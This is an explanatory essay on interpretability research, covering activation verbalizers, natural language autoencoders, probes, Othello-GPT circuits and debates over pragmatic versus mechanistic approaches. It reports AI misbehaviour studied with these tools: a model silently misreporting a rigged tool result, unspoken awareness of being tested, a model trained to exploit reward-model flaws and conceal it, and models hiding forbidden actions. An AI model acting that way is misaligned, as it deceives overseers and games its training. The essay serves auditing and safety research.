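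The training exercise also suggests how an oracle could mislead. Suppose a model is given a contract that contains a trap, and an analyst asks the oracle whether the model has detected it. The oracle might recover the gist of the contract from the activation, spot the trap itself, and answer "yes" even if the target model had not detected it. Barez and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that found such shortcuts to be severe and common in existing verbalizers. A powerful enough probe can also compute the answer itself, but a language model can make far more elaborate inferences than any ordinary probe.

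### Natural language autoencoders

A question can also put an answer into the oracle's head, so to speak, by naming the very thing the analyst suspects. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that asks no specific question. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the target model:

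- The activation verbalizer receives one activation in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
- The activation reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. It keeps just the layers up to the one the activation came from, plus a trained linear output step.

If h is the activation, z is the description and AR is the reconstructor, training minimizes the average of

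loss = ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstructor is trained with ordinary regression and the verbalizer with reinforcement learning, where descriptions that lead to a smaller reconstruction error earn a higher reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction explains, which is the same quantity as R² in reverse prediction.

The loss does not require the descriptions to be readable or true. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on short summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They also penalised large changes in the verbalizer's behaviour during reinforcement learning. Training on the summaries alone gave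 an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered this only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on their ordinary meaning.

The descriptions also became more informative on tests with known answers, although some gains were small. On one classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

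An analyst can also test a description by editing it. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model along the difference:

steering direction = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

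The model then ended its rhyme with "mouse" or "house" in about half of the attempts. Some completions were odd, such as one about a mouse "in a house of a cat". The experiment shows that the description captured something that affects the rhyme, though perhaps not a complete plan.

A second experiment makes it less likely that such edits merely promote the words they contain. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description produced a steering direction that made odd answers much more common than a random vector did. The original behaviour was fragile, though, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

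### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In the conversation where the model unexpectedly switched to Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. In five conversations that switched to five different languages, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model switched to and rarely any other foreign language. The researchers therefore suspected that the training data included examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

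In another case, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. It reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. A separate analysis tracing the influence of SAE features supported this account. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the tool's result, so the researchers did not conclude that it had planned to deceive.

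In the audit, the researchers also looked for unspoken awareness of being tested. They read the descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response as "aware" if any description referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding, 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, and less than 1% in real conversations on claude.ai. The rate was above 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.

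These rates depend heavily on the counting rule. If each description had an independent 1% chance of wrongly mentioning an evaluation, about 39% of responses would count as aware with 50 descriptions, but only 10% with ten. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the rates only to compare conditions. The method can also miss awareness. On a blackmail scenario, it flagged fewer responses than reading the model's output did, partly because 50 tokens are a small part of a long response. Even the descriptions taken right next to a written suspicion did not mention it.

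To check the measure, the researchers made 11 evaluations more realistic, and the rate fell or stayed the same in all of them. But the same pattern would appear if the verbalizer recovered the gist of the prompt and then classified it as a test or not. Steering is a better check because it changes the activations without changing the prompt. Adding a direction for "this is a test" raised the rate in all six evaluations tested, and subtracting it lowered the rate. This shows that the verbalizer responds to that direction, but not that every description mentioning a test reflects a belief the model already had.

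### Finding a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had given a hidden motive. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these flaws and to hide that it was doing so.

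An AI agent then questioned the model, using various tools, and succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting such flaws. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents with other interpretability tools but no NLA. An SAE trained on general text found features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for what connected them. An SAE can miss a concept that is rare in its training text.

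The low success rate shows that the problem is far from solved. Agents that could search the original documents found the answer easily, and an NLA did not help them further. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. The choice of layer mattered too, since an NLA trained on a later layer named specific habits but not the motive behind them.

It is also unclear whether the NLA's description reflected what the target model was representing or knowledge in the verbalizer's own weights. The verbalizer began as a copy of the modified model, so its weights contained what that model had learned about the invented study. The activation for a recipe with chocolate might have led the verbalizer to mention the study even if the target model was not representing it at that moment. The description could still help an auditor find what is hidden in the weights,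 but it may not be a record of what the model was representing when it processed the recipe.

### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false claims about the target model's input text, and further training did not reduce the rate. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The descriptions were right more often about general themes than about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim from a description increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

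An analyst can check a description's claims about the text against the text, but claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to check, and accurate reconstruction does not verify them. The reconstructor is built from the target model's early layers, so a good summary of the prompt may be enough for it to produce a similar activation, and the descriptions do sometimes quote the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that because an NLA receives only one activation, it has less opportunity to add its own inferences than a model that rereads the whole conversation. They call this argument speculative and acknowledge that the verbalizer could describe things the activation does not encode.

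### Choosing a method

The best method depends on what the researcher already knows and how much text there is to examine.

| Starting point | Method to try first | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known concept with labelled examples | Linear probe | Collecting labels | Learning a shortcut |
| A known concept without labels | Jacobian lens with a word list | Fitting the lens once per model | Missing ideas that no single word expresses |
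| A specific question about a few activations | Activation oracle | Training a language model | An answer inferred from the question or prompt |
| A large collection of texts and no hypothesis | SAE | Training the dictionary and interpreting its features | Missing rare concepts |
| A few strange transcripts and no hypothesis | NLA | Hundreds of tokens of output per activation | Invented details |

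NLAs take too much compute for routine monitoring. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and reading every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. A probe or an SAE can process far more text. An auditor might therefore use an NLA to form a hypothesis from a few transcripts, then collect labelled examples and train a probe to detect the same thing in a much larger set.

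Probes and SAEs may also detect information that a verbalizer cannot describe. For example, a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can find it in the activations. But an NLA might detect information that the model encodes nonlinearly, which a linear probe would miss.

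## When is representation-level understanding enough, and when is a circuit needed?

Representation-level understanding is usually enough to detect a known concept or to steer a model, as long as tests on realistic inputs confirm the result. A circuit is more useful when researchers need to know why a model behaves as it does, or how it will behave on untested inputs. A small model trained on a board game illustrates the difference, because researchers have studied it at both levels and know the rules it had to learn.

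### A board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the same color, and the trapped discs then change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token named the square of one move, such as E3, and the model received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, down from 93% before. When a quarter of all possible games were left out of the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02% on games excluded from that data, so the model had not simply memorized the games.

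Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% to 29% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified 1.7% at the best layer, compared with 26% on the untrained network. To test whether the model uses this information, the team edited the activations until the probe classified one square as a different color. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, with an average of 0.12 errors (legal moves left out plus illegal ones included), compared with 2.7 without the edit.

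*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that a linear probe is enough if the labels are right. Replacing the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", where "mine" refers to the player about to move, raised the best accuracy of a linear probe from 75% to 99.6%.

An invented example shows why the labels matter. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The second is 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the black cases from the white ones, but the first number alone separates "mine" from "yours". A linear probe for color can still identify empty squares. With random guesses for the other squares,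 it would be right about three quarters of the time overall, which is roughly how well the color probes did.

The new directions also made editing simpler. Adding a vector at each layer was enough to change a disc's owner, with an average of 0.10 errors, or to remove a disc, with an average of 0.02.

### Many local rules

The probes and edits show that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it to predict moves. They don't show how it computes the board from a list of moves, or how it gets from the board to the legal moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as a representation of a world that is ideally a homomorphism, meaning that changes in the representation correspond to changes in the world. For Othello-GPT, each move would have to match an update of the internal board. A board probe tests only whether the internal board agrees with the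 actual board after each move.

Othello-GPT cannot update the board one move at a time, as a person would, because each update would take at least one layer and a game can have more moves (up to 60) than the model has layers. Studies of individual neurons suggest that it relies on many local rules instead. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such rule, which Lin and colleagues found in 2024. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a neuron shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs". This rule covers only one line from one square, whereas a general procedure would check lines the same way everywhere on the board. The rule is also approximate, because it checks whether B4 and C4 hold discs, not whose discs they are. The model could not be so accurate unless other components corrected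 the rule's mistakes.

Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activation from up to four yes-or-no questions, such as whether E2 is "mine". In layer 5 (counting from 0), the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

They also tested whether the rules matter. For each square, they chose one pattern of discs that makes a move there legal and set the neurons that respond to this pattern to zero. Outside the central four-by-four area, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. This tenfold difference supports the view that the rules matter, but the move kept at least 1% of its original probability in more than 90% of the positions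 with the chosen pattern, so the model has other ways to recognize legal moves. Singh and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Maar of circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move and don't follow local rules, so local rules alone are also an incomplete description of the model.

Nanda and colleagues had found another sign of multiple mechanisms. From about the middle of the game, the model often had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common toward the end, possibly because few empty squares remain and most of them are legal, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet editing the model's representation of the board still changed its predictions in end games, with only 0.11 errors on average, so the representation affects the output even when the model may not need all of it.

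A researcher with only the probes and edits might have concluded that the model always works out the board and then applies the rules of Othello to it. But the component-level study depended on the earlier discovery of the right labels for squares, "mine" and "theirs". The neurons' rules use these labels, so a researcher who began with single neurons would have had trouble making sense of them.

### Does the model extrapolate from its world model?

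*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) proposed the inductive bias probe, which gives a trained model a small amount of data for a new task and examines how the model extrapolates. For example, different sequences of moves in Othello can lead to the same board. If a researcher teaches the model to give one of these sequences a new label that depends only on the board, a model that extrapolates from the board should give the others the same label. Unlike a classifier trained on activations, this probe needs no access to them.

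Vafa and colleagues applied the test to Othello, lattice problems and planetary orbits. The orbit model predicted the paths of planets very accurately. A good world model for this task would be Newton's mechanics, in which a force determines each planet's motion. But when they had the model predict forces and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they got a nonsensical law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) adds that gravitational forces did not emerge in the transformer's internal representations even with 20 billion tokens of training data. It compares the model to Kepler, who described the shape of the orbits without explaining them as Newton later did.

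A model can fail this test even if it has a representation and uses it. It might use its representation of the board to predict moves but rely on something simpler when it learns a new task. The test is most relevant when developers plan to adapt a model. Vafa and colleagues found that models that did better on it also did better after further training on tasks that depend on the world model.

### Tracing a direction through the network

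A linear probe can be the starting point for a circuit, because the residual stream is a sum. If we leave out rescaling, a probe's score is also a sum, with one term for each component that wrote to the stream:

w·h = w·(token vector) + Σ w·(output of each attention head and MLP)

Suppose a probe scores 2.1 at some token. The token vector contributes 0.1, one attention head contributes 1.5, another 0.9, and an MLP −0.4. The first head is the natural place to look for the computation that produced the score.

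Nanda and colleagues used this approach to find out how Othello-GPT recognizes empty squares. Attention heads in the first layer copy information about earlier moves to the current position. The vector they write for a move had an average cosine similarity of −0.86 with the probe's "empty" direction for that square, so the model essentially treats a square as empty if nobody has moved there. The probe distinguished empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before these heads and 98.9% after them. The calculation for "mine" and "yours" is harder to trace because a disc can change owner many times.

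In larger models, a single direction may not describe what a circuit computes. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, an October 2025 study in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text with a fixed line width. The model has to compare the current line's character count with the line width, then check whether the next word fits. It encodes the character count as a position along a curve that spans several dimensions. Attention heads rotate this curve to compare it with a similar curve for the line width.

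A simplified version with invented numbers shows how a rotation can measure the remaining space. Each character moves a point 3 degrees around a unit circle, so a width of 40 characters is at 120 degrees and a count of 36 is at 108. A head that rotates the count forward by 12 degrees makes the two points coincide, and their dot product is 1, the maximum. For a count of 20, the same head gives cos 48°, or 0.67. The head therefore responds most strongly when four characters remain. It gives the same result for two remaining characters as for six, so the model needs another head with a different rotation to tell these apart. A probe could have read the count accurately without revealing this comparison. The circuit would also be hard to understand without the curve, because the heads' weights would look like arbitrary numbers.

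Circuit analysis can also explain an unwanted behaviour. In November 2025, Anthropic reported on 129 two-option questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku always answered correctly. When the user first stated a harmful purpose, accuracy fell to 48.1%. How much an attention head reads from an earlier token depends on the dot product of a query vector at the current token and a key vector at the earlier one. In this case, harm features in the keys combined with a refusal feature in the query to lower the correct answer's attention score, so the heads that normally find that answer no longer attended to it. Steering against the refusal feature alone restored accuracy to 93%.

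The 48.1% result is close to guessing, whereas a model that deliberately chose the wrong option would score well below 50%. This fits the finding that the heads failed to identify the correct answer. A probe for harmful intent would probably have detected the difference between the two sets of prompts, but it would not have shown how that difference led to wrong answers. The analysis covers one model and a very simple kind of question, and Anthropic presented it as preliminary.

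### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed explaining information-processing systems at three levels. A 2024 paper by He, Achterberg and colleagues applies these levels to neural networks and illustrates them with a cash register. The table adds Othello-GPT as a second example.

| Level | Question | Cash register | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system do? | It adds prices | It predicts legal moves |
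| Algorithmic and representational | What steps does it take, and in what form does it store information? | It adds decimal digits from right to left and carries | It stores squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" and applies many local rules |
| Implementation | Which physical parts carry out the steps? | Gears or electronic circuits | Particular neurons and attention heads |

He et al. recommend that every study state which level its main claim concerns. For deception, a computational question is what counts as success for a deceptive model. An algorithmic question is how the model combines what it represents as true with an intention to deceive. An implementation question is which layers or attention heads do this. They think most interpretability research has focused on implementation and left the computational level relatively unexplored.

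Probing is reasonably called "intermediate" because it belongs to the middle level. But identifying a representation with a probe may not be enough to identify the algorithm, since many algorithms can use the same representation. If we know that a cash register stores decimal digits, we can rule out some methods of addition, but we still don't know whether it adds from right to left. Circuit analysis can describe both the algorithm and its implementation, which is the lowest level. The nine attention heads in the film-review circuit are part of the implementation, while the finding that the model stores a summary at "movie" describes a step of its algorithm.

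Findings at one level also limit the possible explanations at another. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) argues that single neurons can reveal a brain's algorithm when biological constraints restrict the possible algorithms and shape how neurons respond. The paper argues that researchers would be unwise to ignore useful evidence, but it does not claim that single neurons are the only way to find the algorithm. The Othello neurons are an example from an artificial network, since they revealed local rules that the board probes had missed.

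### The case for studying AI from the top down

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that researchers should start with high-level properties because AI models are complex systems. Meteorologists predict the weather without tracking every molecule, and Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering as the equivalent approach for AI.

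They also argue that a short mechanistic explanation may be impossible. A large model's weights can take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could describe the model's behaviour, a much smaller model should have been able to produce it. Any summary people can understand would leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

Their third argument is based on the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task. The explanation was only partial, because those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

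The argument about summaries applies even more strongly to representation engineering, because a direction is a much shorter description than a circuit and so should miss more unusual cases. The high-stakes probe made this kind of error when it responded to "emergency exit doors". The record is also less one-sided than Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest, because two of their five examples of failure are not about circuits. Saliency maps are a form of input attribution, and sparse autoencoders find directions. Their argument is most convincing against trying to explain a whole large model, and much weaker against finding a circuit for one behaviour, because such a circuit can be short enough to understand and test.

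### The pragmatic turn at Google DeepMind

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues propose that researchers choose a problem that matters for safety and measure progress on a proxy task, a concrete task with a measurable result. Researchers should use a proxy task only if success on it would convince them that they were closer to solving the real problem. Nanda and colleagues also recommend "method minimalism", which means starting with prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing more complex methods only if these fail.

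One reason for the change was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 trying to make the autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately with few active features, but could not say how much accuracy would be enough or what a small improvement meant. It learned more from practical tests, such as the comparison with linear probes on unfamiliar prompts.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda called the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead". He sees no realistic way to understand models well enough for robust guarantees because they are so messy (*Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*). The team does not rule out that ambitious work could succeed with more time, and it does not ask everyone to stop pursuing it.

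Critics reply that researchers can succeed on a proxy task without understanding the model. The team presents the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from evaluation awareness as an example to follow, but that work did not explain how the model recognizes a test. Researchers who continue only the projects that beat simple baselines may also abandon work whose benefits would take longer to appear. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* compares this to asking Newton or Darwin to justify their work by its practical effects before they had a theory. Another commenter answers that most progress comes from small improvements.

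Part of this disagreement is about how much understanding safety requires. Simple methods with measurable benefits are the better choice if a series of partial safeguards can reduce the risk enough. But if safety depends on predicting how a much more capable model will behave in new situations, today's proxy tasks may reward the wrong methods. The team still recommends some open-ended exploration, with a time limit and then a proxy task to check whether the findings are real.

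### The case for full reverse engineering

Some researchers think the ambitious goal has become more realistic. Many had stopped studying single neurons because neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things, which they attributed to superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argues that the most famous evidence for this was misread. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image network, were easy to interpret. With standard improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% were.

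Language models also look more interpretable than they did in 2023, when researchers at OpenAI judged about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by their most generous measure. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles" and estimates, from preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Apparently unrelated jobs often have a common history. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The percentages depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on what counts as one job, and Cammarata presents the overall argument as a working hypothesis. The companion study *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are active on few inputs, have short descriptions and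 respond predictably.

Even if we understood every neuron, we would still have to explain the connections between them. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the ambitious hope of reading a network like a computer program and finding a description that holds in every context. One obstacle is interference. Suppose feature A writes to a two-number residual stream along (1, 0), and feature B reads from it along (0.6, 0.8). The connection between them has a strength of 0.6, which suggests that A activates B. But if A and B never occur in the same text, the connection has no function and exists only because the stream has too few dimensions to keep all features separate.

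Turner and colleagues studied this in a one-layer transformer by measuring how strongly each connection affects the output and whether it helps. Anthropic had already found that many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens. Researchers can ignore such connections when explaining ordinary behaviour, but ignoring them is riskier when predicting how the model will respond to unusual text, which may activate A and B together for the first time.

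### Anthropic's change of priorities

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability, compared with 100 to 200 on reverse engineering. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had also moved toward practical work, putting more emphasis on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team's main goal had been to understand neural networks' mechanisms completely.

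One reason is that reading a model's output is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that developers need to find out what led models to cause real incidents, including cyberattacks on people and systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions.

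These two reasons call for different kinds of evidence. A probe can provide the reliable signal that monitoring needs without a full explanation, but investigating an incident requires finding its causes, so circuits are still needed under the new priorities. Lindsey's team also plans to study models at several levels of abstraction.

Barez and colleagues treat the question of when mechanistic understanding is necessary as an open problem. The strongest case for it is a model that behaves well in tests while pursuing a different goal, which behavioural tests can miss. Barez and colleagues caution that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are adequate for such cases, and list false confidence from a partial or wrong explanation as a risk.

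### Choosing a level by purpose

The evidence supports a different starting point for each of five common purposes.

| Purpose | Where to start | When to study the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a known concept | A probe, tested on data from the setting where it will run | When the probe makes errors that more varied data does not fix |
| Steering behaviour | A mean-difference direction, with tests for side effects | When similar directions have different effects |
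| Finding a cause | Changes to the prompt, then causal tests on directions | When the question is how one factor leads to another |
| Showing that a capability is absent | Serious attempts to elicit the capability, including further training | When a known mechanism is necessary for it |
| Giving a guarantee | Restrictions outside the model | When the model is small enough to analyse completely |

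When a probe is used for detection, its errors on realistic inputs matter more than an explanation of how it works. A circuit can still help repair the probe. For example, if most of the probe's score comes from an attention head that copies one suspicious word, the developer knows to add harmless texts with that word to the training data.

Steering is similar, because the developer can measure the intended effect and the side effects. The main danger is a side effect that nobody thought to test for. Tracing the downstream connections can suggest which side effects to test.

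The cause of a model's behavior can mean a mechanism inside the network or something in its training data. In the multiple-choice study, the cause was a mechanism, and finding it required circuit analysis. When Claude Opus 4.6 unexpectedly answered in Russian, the useful cause was in the training data, and descriptions of activations were enough to point to it. A circuit would have shown how the model produced the Russian answer, but not why it had learned to.

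It is much harder to show that a model lacks some information or capability than to show that it has it. A failed probe is weak evidence that information is missing, since linear probes for black and white failed on Othello-GPT even though the model represented the board almost perfectly. Disabling a known circuit does not prove that a capability is gone either, because the model may have another route to the same answer, as Othello-GPT does for legal moves. If 300 attempts to elicit a capability in behavioural tests all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1% (with 95% confidence), and this bound applies only to attempts of the same kind.

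A guarantee must cover every input within its scope, including inputs designed to cause failure. The evidence for probes and circuits comes from samples of inputs, so neither provides such a guarantee. Even in a model as small as Othello-GPT, simple rules describe fewer than half of the neurons in the layer where the rules work best. A developer who must be certain that a language model will not delete a database should therefore deny it permission to do so, which works however the model represents its goals.
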